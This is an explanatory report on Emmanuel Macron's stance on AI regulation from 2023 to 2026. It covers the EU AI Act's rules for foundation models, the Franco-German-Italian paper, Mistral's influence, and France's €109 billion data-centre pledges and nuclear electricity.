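# Emmanuel Macron on AI regulation, risk and European competitiveness, 2023–2025

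## What was Europe deciding in 2023, and what did Macron say at VivaTech?

Emmanuel Macron has been president of France since 2017. Between 2023 and 2025, he argued that Europe had to build its own artificial intelligence companies before it regulated them strictly, and he also called for global rules on the technology. In 2023, the European Union was finishing the AI Act, its law on artificial intelligence. Negotiators reached political agreement on it in December 2023, and it entered into force in August 2024. Macron set out most of his case on 14 June 2023 at VivaTech, the yearly technology fair in Paris.

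A French president has much more power at home than in Brussels. Macron appoints the prime minister and chairs the cabinet, though his allies lost their majority in the National Assembly in June 2022. In the EU he sits in the European Council, where heads of state and government set the Union's direction but pass no laws. The European Commission proposes laws, and the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where national ministers vote, must agree on one text. In the Council of the EU, 15 of the 27 member states can approve a law if they represent at least 65% of the EU's population, and France has about 15%. Macron therefore could not veto the AI Act, but he could instruct his ministers, look for allies among other governments, and argue in public.

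Macron had announced a national AI strategy at a summit on 29 March 2018, alongside a report by the mathematician and member of parliament Cédric Villani (Cassard, 2019, *Sommet sur l'intelligence artificielle*). The strategy had a budget of €1.5 billion. In June 2023 a minister gave its results in an answer published by the Assemblée nationale: four research centres, twice as many graduates, 600 specialised start-ups, and a further €1.2 billion from France 2030, the state's general investment plan. These are the government's own figures, and they do not show whether any of those start-ups could compete with the American laboratories, which was Macron's main question by 2023.

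### The AI Act and foundation models

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its basic approach is to regulate particular uses of AI, such as hiring or medicine, with legal duties that grow with the harm a use could do. It sets four levels of risk, from minimal to unacceptable. The EU's internal market commissioner, Thierry Breton (2023), gave examples in *Artificial intelligence*. The law would ban social scoring, in which a state rates its citizens using data captured without their knowledge. Software that interprets X-rays would need certification before anyone used it, much as a new car model needs approval. Chatbots and image generators would have to meet transparency duties. Breton said most other applications carried no risk that needed a rule.

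Foundation models fit this scheme badly. A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that developers can adapt to many uses; the Act's final text uses the term "general-purpose AI model". The company that trains one cannot know whether a customer will use it to build a video game or a tool for sorting job applicants. If the law regulates only uses, the duties fall on the customer, who may be unable to inspect or correct the underlying model. But a developer with legal duties must pay to comply even when every actual use is harmless.

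The member states agreed their common position in December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. They largely postponed rules for general-purpose systems. The duties for high-risk uses would apply to these systems only once the Commission had worked out how. Parliament went further in the position it adopted on 14 June 2023, the day Macron spoke at VivaTech. Developers of foundation models would have to assess and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and register their models in an EU database before release. If their models generated text or images, they would also have to disclose that the output came from AI, guard against illegal content, and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

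Meanwhile, some of the people building these models had begun to warn of catastrophe. In March 2023 an open letter called for laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. On 30 May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

On 8 June Macron held a private meeting on AI at the Élysée, the presidential palace. According to Bloomberg's *Macron Polishes France's AI Agenda in Meeting With Meta, Google* (2023), he mostly wanted to listen, and the guests discussed France's place in the AI race, the technology's good and bad effects on society, and the AI Act. The guests included Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist; Joëlle Barral of Google Research; Antoine Bordes of the defence start-up Helsing; Laurent Daudet of the AI company LightOn; Charles Gorintin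 of the insurer Alan; and Arthur Mensch, co-founder of a new Paris company, Mistral AI. Everyone Bloomberg named worked for a company, and none came from a regulator or a consumer or civil liberties group, though the list may be incomplete.

### Mensch's question and Macron's answer

Six days later Mensch was on stage with Macron at VivaTech, one of four entrepreneurs who could each ask him one question. Mistral had just confirmed that it had raised €105 million to build a European competitor to ChatGPT. According to O'Brien (2023), in *Government Gone Wild*, the American fund Lightspeed led the round, and Bpifrance, the French public investment bank, also invested. The founding shareholders included Gorintin and Cédric O, a former French digital minister. The state therefore already had a financial interest in Mistral when Mensch asked Macron about regulation.

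The French Tech Journal's *In The Spotlight* (2023) translated the exchange. Mensch said that France and Europe must not depend too heavily on their partners for such an important technology, and asked how they planned to help European champions emerge. He accepted that regulation was necessary but said that, as the discussions in Parliament stood, "there is a strong risk that regulation will hamper innovation".

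Macron answered for 16 minutes. He began with the 2018 strategy, then said France was well positioned in continental Europe, a little behind the British, and moving much more slowly than the United States and China. The gap with the United States was clear in funding. Press reports in January had put Microsoft's new investment in OpenAI at $10 billion, nearly ninety times what Mistral had raised in a round that set a French record.

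After discussing the lag, Macron turned to regulation. In the law firm Kramer Levin's translation, he said the priority was to speed up research and innovation and build a strong ecosystem, while taking part in regulation "with the broadest possible scope", because "the tighter the scope, the more rigidity we create for innovation."

Macron's claim makes more sense if "scope" means the range of countries a law covers rather than the range of technologies, since a law covering fewer technologies would normally burden fewer companies. European companies are at a disadvantage if a rule binds only them, but not if their American and British competitors have to follow it too. His other remarks that day support this reading. He wanted Britain and the United States in the discussions, and suggested roles for UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, and the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, both with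 headquarters in Paris.

Macron then warned that the worst scenario would be for Europe to spend far less on AI than its American and Chinese rivals and yet begin with regulation, according to AFP's *Macron demands French AI 'champions'* (2023). He called this possible and said he would not support it. Kramer Levin has nearly the same sentence, but adds a failure to create leading companies, so the gist does not depend on one translation. In December 2023, Macron made a separate but similar criticism of the newly agreed Act, over foundation models. He had already made the core of that criticism at VivaTech six months earlier, when the final negotiations were only just beginning.

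Macron's worst case combined low investment with regulating first, and he did not say that regulation alone would be a disaster. Europe could avoid that case by spending more, without changing the law. He also told Mensch that the priority was "to do things at the same time", a milder position than building first and regulating later. The timing also weakens his warning. Kramer Levin expected none of the Act's provisions to apply before 2025 or, more likely, 2026, so European companies could count on at least about eighteen months to build before they had to comply. A defender of Macron could answer that investors look ahead, and that a start-up raising money in 2023 already has to explain how it will comply in 2026. That is plausible, although the expected law had not kept investors away from Mistral.

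### "Regulating too slowly"

One quotation from the same day seems to suggest the opposite. In the Associated Press report carried by Newsday (2023), Macron said that "we're too far behind in terms of innovation and we're regulating too slowly". The report gives the quotation only in English, so it may be mistranslated and is weak evidence by itself, but the rest of the report makes it believable. Macron praised the EU's "good debate" but complained that the rules would be based on nearly obsolete knowledge by the time they came out. He was also "very cautious" about making them too rigid. AFP separately reported that he had encouraged the EU to pass AI rules as soon as possible.

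These remarks describe a law that arrives late and is then hard to change. The Commission drafted its proposal in 2021, before ChatGPT, to apply around 2026. Jean-Matthieu Schertzer, a data scientist interviewed in IO+'s *France tries to claim its spot in the AI battlefield*, said that if a new dangerous use appeared, the Commission would need to find an agreement before adding it to the high-risk list. He still thought sorting by risk was the right approach and doubted that the EU could have done much better.

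The quotation fits Macron's complaint about obsolete rules but fits less well with his worst case, because a government that regulates too slowly seems unlikely to regulate first. The two remarks are compatible if he wanted quick, light rules and heavy investment at once, which is probably the fairest reading. But that reading doesn't explain how lawmakers could move faster while also waiting until they understood the technology better.

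### What the €500 million was for

Macron said on stage, "We're going to invest like crazy," and announced €500 million to create AI "champions". The French government's *France 2030 : Emmanuel Macron annonce un effort sans précédent de la France* (2023), issued two days later, assigns the money to universities and schools, although "champions" suggests companies. An international jury would pick between five and ten of them as "IA-clusters", centres for research and training. The aims were to keep at least three French institutions in the world's top 50 for AI and to double the number of high-level specialists.

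Smaller sums came closer to what Mensch needed. The plan set aside €40 million for shared generative AI resources, such as open training data, and €25 million to help ordinary companies adopt the technology. It also promised more computing power for Jean Zay, a public supercomputer on which researchers had trained Bloom, an early large open model. A far bigger machine, funded jointly by France and the EU, was to follow in 2025. Campus France's *France bets on artificial intelligence* also mentions €7 billion that institutional investors were to put into technology companies, but that was private money and not only for AI.

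Jean-Noël Barrot, the digital minister, said the next day that the top priority was to see state-of-the-art European models emerge "in the next few months". Both this goal and training may be worth paying for, but the training money, which was the larger sum, did little to meet his deadline because the new clusters would produce engineers towards 2030.

### Global rules, and the question of extinction

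Macron also spoke to the American broadcaster CNBC at the fair, in an interview that Newsio's *Macron* republished. "I think we need a global regulation," he said, adding that even the American companies agreed. He thought the G7, a group of large democracies, and the OECD would make a good platform for it. He wanted language models to be safe and unbiased, with whatever society forbids also forbidden in the model. He also held that people had a right to know when a photo or video was made by AI.

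These demands are modest, but they fit poorly with the French complaint about Parliament. A ban on illegal output applies to the model itself, whatever its use, and Parliament had voted that same day for safeguards against illegal content and for labels on AI output. Macron therefore cannot have objected to every rule on models. He more plausibly objected to rules that only Europe would apply, or to the heavier duties such as risk assessment before release.

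Macron's recorded remarks that day did not mention extinction. The idea that he dismissed the risk comes from the headline of a Fortune article, *France President Emmanuel Macron isn't worried about A.I. destroying humanity* (Vanham and Gordon, 2023). The article contrasts American AI leaders, who were warning Washington that the technology could destroy humanity, with Macron, who was urging French start-ups to catch up. It quotes only his words about investing like crazy. Promising money for AI doesn't show that he was unworried about it, and he spoke about its dangers on other occasions. According to the VivaTech coverage, the risks he raised himself were bias, illegal content and undeclared fakes.

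The spring's warnings did come up at the fair. VivaTech's *Digital Sovereignty* records a panel on 15 June with Barrot and Olivier Sichel, deputy head of the French public investor Caisse des Dépôts. Sichel said he was one of the few Europeans who had signed the March letter. He said he had not really wanted the pause, but had signed because the letter said that elected policymakers, and not only the heads of technology companies, should decide the future of AI.

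### Breton on legal certainty

On 18 June the Commission published a statement by Breton, based on an interview with the newspaper Le Parisien. It does not mention Macron, but given its timing and subject, it is reasonable to read it as a reply to him. Breton claimed that regulation "gives start-ups the legal certainty they need to innovate". He compared AI with the car, which brought freedom first, then accidents, then road safety rules. He said this was not the time to pause, urged Parliament and the member states to adopt the law within months, and proposed a voluntary "AI Pact" under which companies would prepare for the law before 2026.

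Barrot had made much the same case three days earlier. He told the VivaTech audience that regulation and innovation did not contradict each other. When an AI system in a car or a hospital causes an accident, he argued, someone has to be liable, and businesses will hesitate to buy such systems until they know who. Common rules would also give a French start-up one European market instead of 27 national ones. He was content to see developers document and audit their systems for sensitive uses.

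The disagreement was therefore narrower than the speeches suggest, and it concerned foundation models. Barrot said Parliament had gone too far by putting generative models under the same constraints as the most sensitive uses, whatever their final purpose. He overstated this, since Parliament had written a separate list of duties for these models, but those duties did apply regardless of use. Breton's argument does not resolve this objection, because legal certainty helps a company that knows what its product is for but does not by itself make compliance affordable for a small company whose model could serve almost any purpose. Breton mentioned only transparency duties for systems like ChatGPT, which was less than Parliament had just voted for. In June, Barrot announced that France would push back against Parliament's additions in the negotiations. By November, Macron was stating the French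 position himself. AFP's *France Prez Emmanuel Macron warns against over regulating artificial intelligence* (2023) reported that he asked the EU to regulate "the uses, rather than the technologies themselves".

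## Why did Macron warn that Europe would regulate things it no longer produces?

Macron made that request on 17 November 2023, in a video message to a start-up event in Paris. The former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the French billionaires Xavier Niel and Rodolphe Saadé were there to launch Kyutai, a non-profit AI laboratory with almost €300 million. AFP reported that Macron told them regulation "must be controlled, not punitive, to preserve innovation". Negotiators from Parliament, the Council of the EU and the Commission hoped to finish the AI Act on 6 December but still disagreed about foundation models.

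### The three-country paper

That weekend the press obtained a joint paper from France, Germany and Italy, the EU's three largest economies. *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023) called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Each developer of a foundation model would have to publish a model card, a document describing what the model can do and where it fails. The card might give the model's size, intended use and limits, and the results of bias studies and of security tests in which people try to make the model misbehave. A governance body could write guidelines and check the cards, and companies could report a developer that broke the code.

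The paper was "not punitive" in the literal sense that it proposed no sanctions at first. The EU could set them up later, after an impact assessment, if developers repeatedly broke their transparency commitments during an observation period and did not correct the breaches. The three governments argued that the inherent risks "lie in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself". *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* (Meyer, 2023) explained that, in practice, the strict rules could apply to the ChatGPT app but not to GPT-4, the model underneath it.

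The governments also rejected a "two-tier approach", which would have placed heavier duties on the most powerful models. They gave no reason, and the choice is odd because tiers would have spared small developers such as Mistral. They probably did not want to concede that the law could regulate a model regardless of its use.

The paper mattered because France, Germany and Italy have nearly half the EU's population and, under its voting rules, could have blocked the Act with any fourth member state. Euronews' *EU AI Act* (2023), carrying a Reuters report, expected the agreement to speed up the negotiations. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI, France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules* called it a U-turn that made a tiered compromise less likely. Axel Voss, a leading German member of the European Parliament, rejected it at once. He pointed out that even minimum standards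 for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information for customers, which was what Parliament was asking for. On those points, the two sides disagreed mainly about whether developers' obligations should be enforceable.

France had itself proposed rules for such models in May 2022, according to the AI researcher Gary Marcus, cited in DataEthics.eu's *How the EU Became World Champion in Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*. DataEthics.eu, a critic of the industry, concludes that governments soften on regulation as soon as they have a promising company of their own. The timing is consistent with that, since Mistral was founded in April 2023. But ChatGPT also came out between the two French positions, and it gave every government a reason to reconsider.

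### Mistral's argument and its influence

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, had argued for regulating uses on 16 November, the day before Macron's message. In the statement that Willison (2023) reproduced, Mensch wrote that "we cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage" and compared foundation models to C, a programming language. The law bans malicious software written in C but does not ban C itself. Mensch held that a language model is only a more abstract way of programming a computer, so nothing in its behaviour justified treating it differently.

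The comparison is partly right, because a law on models burdens harmless users along with harmful ones. But someone who wants to write malware in C must already know how, whereas a language model can supply part of that knowledge, and its developer's choices in training affect how much. The engine example also fits poorly, because EU law sets emission limits for the engines of diggers and generators and requires manufacturers to get approval for the engine itself.

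Macron's position was so close to Mensch's that critics looked for a connection, and they pointed to Cédric O. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026), O advised the president and the prime minister on the digital economy from 2017 to 2019 and then served as digital minister until May 2022. In April 2023 he became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral, through a consulting company, and he advised it on public affairs until February 2024. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, publicly objected that former officeholders should not engage in politics on their old portfolio. During government question time, the centrist senator Catherine Morin-Desailly accused O and Mistral of influencing the French position to weaken the law, PYMNTS reported. According to Electron Libre's *The HATVP is investigating a case against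 Cédric O* (2024), the French ethics authority for public officials confirmed in June 2024 that it had opened a file on O, which is not a finding of wrongdoing.

Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that 78% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 involved corporate interests. It concluded that Mistral and its German counterpart Aleph Alpha had been decisive, more than the American giants. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* describes O as playing a "key role" in turning the French government against rules on models. The two accounts share some wording, so they are hardly independent.

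Mistral had unusual access and its interests matched French policy, but this doesn't show that it changed Macron's mind. Macron had his own reasons to want a French competitor to OpenAI, and his digital minister had opposed Parliament's rules for AI models in June. Most likely, the government already wanted to agree with Mistral, and the company gave it arguments and a sense of urgency.

### The researchers' reply

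On 27 November fourteen AI specialists, including Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, and Raja Chatila, a French roboticist, replied in Le Monde with *Renoncer à un encadrement juridique ambitieux de l'intelligence artificielle affaiblirait la position* (Bengio, Chatila and Miailhe, 2023). Like Macron, they argued largely from competitiveness, but they reached the opposite conclusion.

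The signatories argued that a law on uses alone puts the duties on a developer's customers. They said that foundation models are notoriously unreliable and that even their designers do not understand precisely how they work. European industry is strong in safety-critical products such as aircraft, cars and medical devices. Its manufacturers would be liable for faults that began in someone else's model, while the model's supplier, usually American, would not. The signatories therefore supported Parliament's version, under which independent experts would also test the models before release and regularly afterwards. They thought a voluntary code would be too uncertain in practice.

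The disagreement with Macron is about which European companies matter. A paper by the French Treasury found that a few French companies were emerging in model development but that large American firms dominated it. Far more French companies buy models than make them, and rules on developers protect the buyers. Macron could answer that a country that only buys models stays dependent, however well the law protects it. The signatories also predicted that compliance would serve as a label of trust and help European developers sell abroad. They offered no evidence for this prediction, which is the weakest part of their case.

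### What Macron said in Toulouse

On 8 December, after almost 40 hours of talks, the negotiators agreed a deal that included binding rules for foundation models. Three days later Macron criticised it at an event on innovation in Toulouse. In the Financial Times' translation, he said that Europe could decide to regulate much faster and harder than its main competitors, but then "we will regulate things that we will no longer produce or invent". He added that this was "never a good idea". He put France level with Britain in AI, with both very far behind the Chinese and the Americans, and noted that the British would not have these rules on foundation models.

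Macron said it was "never a good idea" to regulate what one does not make. Brussels Signal's *EU's AI regulation framework 'not a good idea', Macron says* applied the phrase to the whole Act, which it described by its bans and its controls on high-risk systems. Those are the rules on uses of AI, which Macron had said he wanted. A reader of that article would conclude that he opposed regulating AI, when his complaint was about the rules on foundation models and about regulating ahead of competitors.

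The Financial Times' account also left out a passage in which Macron welcomed European rules and asked for their regular evaluation, according to Zach Meyers, then an analyst at the Centre for European Reform, a think tank. Brussels Signal reported part of this, quoting Macron's warning that Europe would have to come back to the rules "if we lose leaders or pioneers because of that". With the passage included, Macron's objection is conditional. He accepted that the law would exist and wanted a way to revise it if European developers failed. He was still attacking a three-day-old deal that his own government had helped to negotiate.

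### What the Act asks of developers

The final Act has the two tiers that the three governments opposed. Every developer that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU must keep technical documentation, give companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of its training material. Developers that release a model under a free and open licence are exempt from the first two duties.

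Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", those capable enough to do harm across the whole EU market. The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. Developers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold and change the threshold itself.

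By a rough calculation, the heavy duties did not apply to the model Mistral had when Macron spoke. Training takes about six operations per token (a fragment of text) for each of the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Mistral's first model, released in September 2023, had about 7 billion parameters, so reaching 10^25 operations would have taken well over 200 trillion tokens, more than ten times what Meta reported using for its Llama 3 models the following year. But the duties could apply to the larger models Mistral would need to catch up with OpenAI, which mattered more to Macron because he wanted a champion.

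The French paper did influence the final rules, which made model cards compulsory documentation. The duties applied from August 2025, but the Commission could impose fines only from August 2026. The fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

On 2 February 2024 the ambassadors of all 27 member states approved the Act's text, with France among the last to drop its reservations. France's vote doesn't show that Macron had changed his mind, because by then France had no realistic way to block the deal. ANSA described Rome as having supported Paris only "initially", and Germany had also accepted the deal.

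### Was the warning right?

Macron's warning combines a prediction with a principle, that one should not regulate what one does not produce. The economist Sander Tordoir objected that the EU often regulates products it does not make. It requires a common charger for phones, for example, though hardly anyone makes phones in Europe. Rules on a product protect the people who use it, wherever it comes from, and a continent that imported all its AI models would have at least as much reason to set conditions for them. The principle therefore fails as a general rule, but a weaker version is more plausible. Regulators with no domestic industry to learn from may write worse rules, and a country with no supplier of its own has less power to enforce them.

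Macron predicted that strict rules would cause Europe to stop producing AI. Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's executive vice-president, responded in an interview with the Financial Times at the end of December 2023. Slashdot's *EU Competition Chief Defends AI Act* quotes her making the same case Breton had made in June, that the Act "creates predictability and legal certainty in the market". ANSA reported that she conceded European companies had less access to venture capital than American ones, and said regulation was only part of the answer. Her point about certainty was premature, because developers did not get the detailed code of practice explaining how to comply until July 2025, three weeks before the duties began.

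By January 2025, part of Macron's prediction seemed to have come true. Fortune's *Mistral's secret powerbroker keeps Europe's AI hopes alive* (2025) reported that Europe had several start-ups that could plausibly compete with OpenAI and Google a year earlier, but now had only Mistral. Well-financed companies in Germany and Britain had faltered or stopped making major models. But the Act probably wasn't the main cause. Its duties for models did not yet apply, and Macron himself had held up Britain as free of such rules. Investors may have anticipated the law, and any British company selling in the EU would have had to follow it, but Mistral survived under the same law as the German companies.

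### From criticism to "simplify"

GZERO Media's *France puts the AI in laissez-faire* dates France's more business-friendly approach to late 2023, although Macron had already made much of the case for it at VivaTech that June. He returned to the argument on 10 February 2025, the first evening of the AI Action Summit, when he told investors "We will simplify" and said Europe had to "synchronize with the rest of the world". Gulf Times reported "synchronize" as "resynchronise" and placed the speech in the context of pressure on the EU to regulate AI more lightly.

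The official transcript is less specific. In *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), Macron applied "synchronize" to authorisations and clinical trials "in all the different sectors", and said that the key issue was timing. He promised to approve data centres and clear AI products for the market as quickly as France had rebuilt Notre-Dame. He never named the AI Act. He hoped that the coming European AI strategy would "simplify our regulations", which could include the Act, and left "smart regulation" to the next day's meeting of leaders. The speech can fairly be read as a request for simpler and faster rules, but he didn't ask for the Act to be weakened.

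The Commission was already moving toward lighter regulation. Henna Virkkunen, its digital chief, told Reuters at the summit that the EU had "too much overlapping regulation" and promised to cut it. In May the Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that this shift risked sacrificing democratic safeguards without addressing the deeper obstacles to European AI.

In November 2025 the French and German governments jointly asked for a twelve-month delay to the Act's duties for high-risk uses. The next day the Commission proposed a longer one. Duties for stand-alone uses such as hiring would move from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices from August 2027 to as late as August 2028. The proposal left the duties on general-purpose models in force. Macron had spent 2023 asking the EU to regulate uses rather than models, but France was now asking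 to delay the rules on uses. The two requests are consistent only if he wanted a lighter burden on companies generally and argued for regulating uses as a way to get it.

Macron still supported regulation in principle. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he said "we are determined to continue to shape the rules of the game", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Macron tells AI summit he's determined to 'shape rules' with allies* (2026).

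### Mistral under the rules

In December 2023 Mistral had 22 employees and a valuation of about €2 billion. On 12 May 2026 Mensch told a parliamentary inquiry into France's digital dependence, under oath, that the company had 1,000 staff, a valuation of €12 billion and a target of €1 billion in revenue by the end of the year (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026). About 75% of sales came from Europe. In the same month of 2025, Mistral signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models and Mensch joined other executives in asking for a two-year pause in the Act.

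Mensch told the inquiry that Mistral's compliance team had five people, or one in 200 employees, and handled data protection and copyright law as well as the AI Act. He called this tiresome but "jouable", or manageable, for a company of Mistral's size. He was concerned about newcomers, who he said would be scared off by the rules and leave for the United States, and said France was losing many entrepreneurs this way. He also said regulation favours large companies, because only they can absorb the cost and because the Americans have far more lobbyists in Brussels.

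Mensch has an interest in lighter rules, so his admission that Mistral can cope is more credible. His claim about founders is harder to check, since nobody can count the companies that people decided not to start. He said the main burden was the lack of a single European market, rather than the AI Act. He had signed hundreds of documents to open offices in about ten countries and dealt with different labour, tax and share-option rules in each, and postponing the AI Act would not change those rules.

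## What did Macron promise with "plug, baby, plug", and what became of the €109 billion?

The European companies Macron wanted needed money, customers and computing power as well as lighter rules, and in 2024 he increasingly presented these needs as a question of sovereignty. In a speech at the Sorbonne on 25 April 2024, he warned that Europe could die. He named AI as one of five sectors in which Europe should lead the world by 2030, along with quantum computing, space, biotechnology and new energy. A month later, he told CNBC that it was "insane" for all the technology giants to be American or Chinese.

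Digital sovereignty means a country's or continent's ability to run its digital economy without depending on foreign suppliers. Macron always saw this as compatible with foreign investment. In the same month as the CNBC interview, he welcomed Microsoft's promise to invest €4 billion in French data centres and related projects. He objected to Europe's lack of its own tech giants, but was happy for foreign ones to build in France. The €109 billion reflected the same position.

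### Who pledged the money

Macron gave the figure on 9 February 2025, in a television interview on the eve of the AI Action Summit. He called it the French equivalent of Stargate, the plan Donald Trump had presented in January, under which OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX would put $500 billion into American data centres over four years. In his speech the next day, Macron specified that the €109 billion was private investment, foreign and French. The French state had collected promises from investors and was not spending the money itself.

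The largest promise came from the United Arab Emirates. Macron and the Emirati president signed an agreement on 6 February for a campus that the French presidency said would be the largest in Europe dedicated to AI, Fortune (2025) reported. Capacity Media's *France secures €109bn AI investment to counter Stargate and US tech dominance* put the cost of the campus at €30 to 50 billion. Brookfield, a Canadian asset manager, promised €20 billion, up to €15 billion of it through its data-centre subsidiary Data4, according to the same article. Iliad, Xavier Niel's telecoms group, promised €3 billion, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2025). Fluidstack, a British cloud company, signed a memorandum with the French government for a supercomputer whose first phase would cost €10 billion, according to World Nuclear News' *France tempts AI firms with its nuclear electricity*.

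| Investor | Pledge | Purpose | How firm in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates, with MGX | €30–50 billion | One campus of about a gigawatt | A range, under an agreement between two governments |
| Brookfield | €20 billion by 2030 | AI infrastructure, mostly data centres | A company's plan |
| Fluidstack | €10 billion | First phase of a supercomputer, due in 2026 | A memorandum of understanding |
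| Iliad | €3 billion | AI infrastructure | A company's plan |
| All others | €26–46 billion, by subtraction | Various | Mixed |

The €109 billion total was less precise than it looks. The Emirati pledge alone could vary by €20 billion, so somebody must have picked a value within that range to reach 109. The pledges also had no common end date, and Macron spoke only of "the years to come". "Private" is a loose description too, because MGX is a state-backed fund and Bpifrance later joined the Emirati campus, which brought in some French public money.

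### Was it France's Stargate?

Macron told investors that the sum was "exactly the same if we compare France to the US". The comparison with the $500 billion Stargate project roughly holds by population. France has about 68 million people, one fifth of the United States' 340 million, and one fifth of $500 billion is $100 billion. The €109 billion was then worth roughly $113 billion (Hallam, 2025, *Macron says France will apply 'Notre Dame strategy' on AI*). Relative to economic output, the French figure is much larger. France's GDP was about $3.2 trillion in 2024 and America's about $29 trillion, so a French Stargate in proportion to GDP would have cost around $55 billion, about half of what Macron announced.

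So his arithmetic is right, but he was comparing one American project with every French one. Amazon, Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet and Meta together planned to invest more than $300 billion in 2025 alone, much of it in data centres for AI. No French companies were spending on anything like that scale. Both headline figures were also ambitions, and nobody had yet raised most of the money for either.

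### The electricity behind the slogan

"Drill, baby, drill" is Trump's slogan for producing more American oil and gas. Macron told the summit that "a good friend" across the ocean kept saying it, and that France had no need to drill. "It's just 'plug, baby, plug'," he said. "Electricity is available, you can plug, it's ready."

AI data centres need a lot of power day and night, and many of their owners have promised to cut emissions. French nuclear power suits them because it is low-carbon and operators can adjust its output in a way they cannot with wind or solar. Macron said nuclear supplied more than 75% of French electricity. In 2024 the share was nearer two thirds, but renewables made up most of the rest, so he was still right that the supply was low-carbon.

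He also said that France had exported 90 terawatt-hours in 2024. Averaged over the year, that is a little over 10 gigawatts, about the output of ten large reactors. France had only about 1.5 gigawatts of data centres in 2026, according to AI Directory, a website summarising a Financial Times report. On those numbers Macron was right that France had power to spare, although in 2022 it had imported more electricity than it exported for the first time in about four decades, after corrosion problems shut many reactors.

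France has ample surplus electricity if most of the promised data centres are never built, but much less to spare if most go ahead. The French competition regulator, the Autorité de la concurrence (2025), cited a projection that data centres would use 19 to 28 terawatt-hours a year in 2035, or 2 to 3 gigawatts of continuous demand. The Shift Project, a think tank that works on cutting carbon emissions, published a much higher figure in *Déploiement actuel et à venir des centres de données en France* (2026). In its high scenario, a large share of the projects with a right to connect to the grid go ahead, and data centres use 80 terawatt-hours in 2035. That is about 9 gigawatts, nearly the whole surplus of 2024.

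The surplus may be gone by then anyway, as the Shift Project warned that France's planned move of cars, heating and factories from fossil fuels to electricity could absorb it by 2035. It saw limited risk of conflict between uses of electricity before that date, unless renewables grow more slowly than planned. It also pointed out that exporting the surplus earns money and replaces fossil-fuel generation in neighbouring countries. A data centre that uses this power may therefore add little to France's own emissions but lead Germany to burn more gas.

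### How fast could anyone plug in?

An annual electricity surplus also does not guarantee a data centre a grid connection. Macron said that the state and local authorities had identified 35 available sites. He promised a Notre-Dame approach, named after the cathedral's five-year rebuilding, and described it this way: "You decide, you streamline all the procedures, somebody is in charge and you deliver." The state-owned electricity company EDF offered four sites of its own at the summit.

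The queue for grid connections is the weak point of this promise. *Pourquoi faut-il jusqu'à neuf ans pour raccorder un data center* (Loupia, 2026) reports, citing the region's planning agency, that operators in the most saturated parts of the Paris region wait up to nine years for a connection, longer than they need to get permits and build. Part of the delay comes from phantom projects, which may never be built but can hold a place in the queue of RTE, the grid operator. Nine years is the worst case, and sites outside Paris may connect much sooner, but many customers are in the Paris region.

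Fifteen months after the speech, advisers were still proposing the fast procedure that Macron had announced. In May 2026 the Groupe de travail numérique sur l'électrification des usages, a working group on electricity and the digital sector, borrowed his slogan for a report titled *Plug Baby Plug*. Its first two proposals were to open the status of "project of major national interest" to data centres and create a single fast track for both permits and grid connection. EDF was also still preparing land. That November, La Lettre's *EDF prépare ses terrains pour les data centers* (2026) reported that it was setting up a unit to clean up old fossil-fuel power stations for data centres.

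Slow grid connections could also undermine the low-carbon case. Some operators in the United States burn gas on site to avoid the wait, and several Irish data centres already had contracts for a gas connection in 2025. The Shift Project found no data centre in France powered directly by gas and no public plan for one.

### What had become of the pledges by late 2026

Investment pledges grew faster than construction. At Choose France 2026, Macron's annual investment summit, companies pledged another €93 billion across 71 projects, according to The Paypers. Up to €75 billion of this came from SoftBank, the Japanese investment group. The projects were to create about 15,600 jobs, or one for every €6 million invested. Data centres employ few people once they are running, so the economic case for them depends on what French companies can do with the computing power.

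SoftBank planned 5 gigawatts in all. According to Digital Watch's *France secures a €75 billion SoftBank investment for AI data centres*, the first phase was to cost €45 billion and provide 3.1 gigawatts in Hauts-de-France, France's northernmost region. SoftBank aimed to have its three sites there running by 2031. It is uncertain whether SoftBank can pay for them, because it has promised so much elsewhere. Two months earlier, it had announced a complex in Ohio that might cost $500 billion, and it was also a partner in Stargate (Fortune, 2026).

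The Ohio project costs $50 billion per gigawatt, while SoftBank's French plan costs €15 billion per gigawatt. The most likely explanation is that the French sum pays for buildings, power equipment and cooling but not for most of the chips. If so, someone else must buy the chips, and that buyer will largely decide what runs on them. The French pledges may also cover different things from one another, so they can't simply be added together.

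The pledges of February 2025 had advanced unevenly:

- **Brookfield** raised its pledge from €20 billion to €30 billion. Data4 was developing two campuses for it in the north, at Cambrai and Escaudain, according to the industry site Baxtel.
- **The Emirati campus** grew from 1 gigawatt to 1.4 and became a joint venture of MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral and the American chipmaker Nvidia. The partners planned to start building near Paris in 2026 and to open by 2028, according to Middle East AI News' *MGX & Bpifrance back 1.4GW Paris AI Campus project*. In June 2026 it was still a plan.
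- **Fluidstack** was due to open its first phase in 2026. Whether it will meet that date is unclear.
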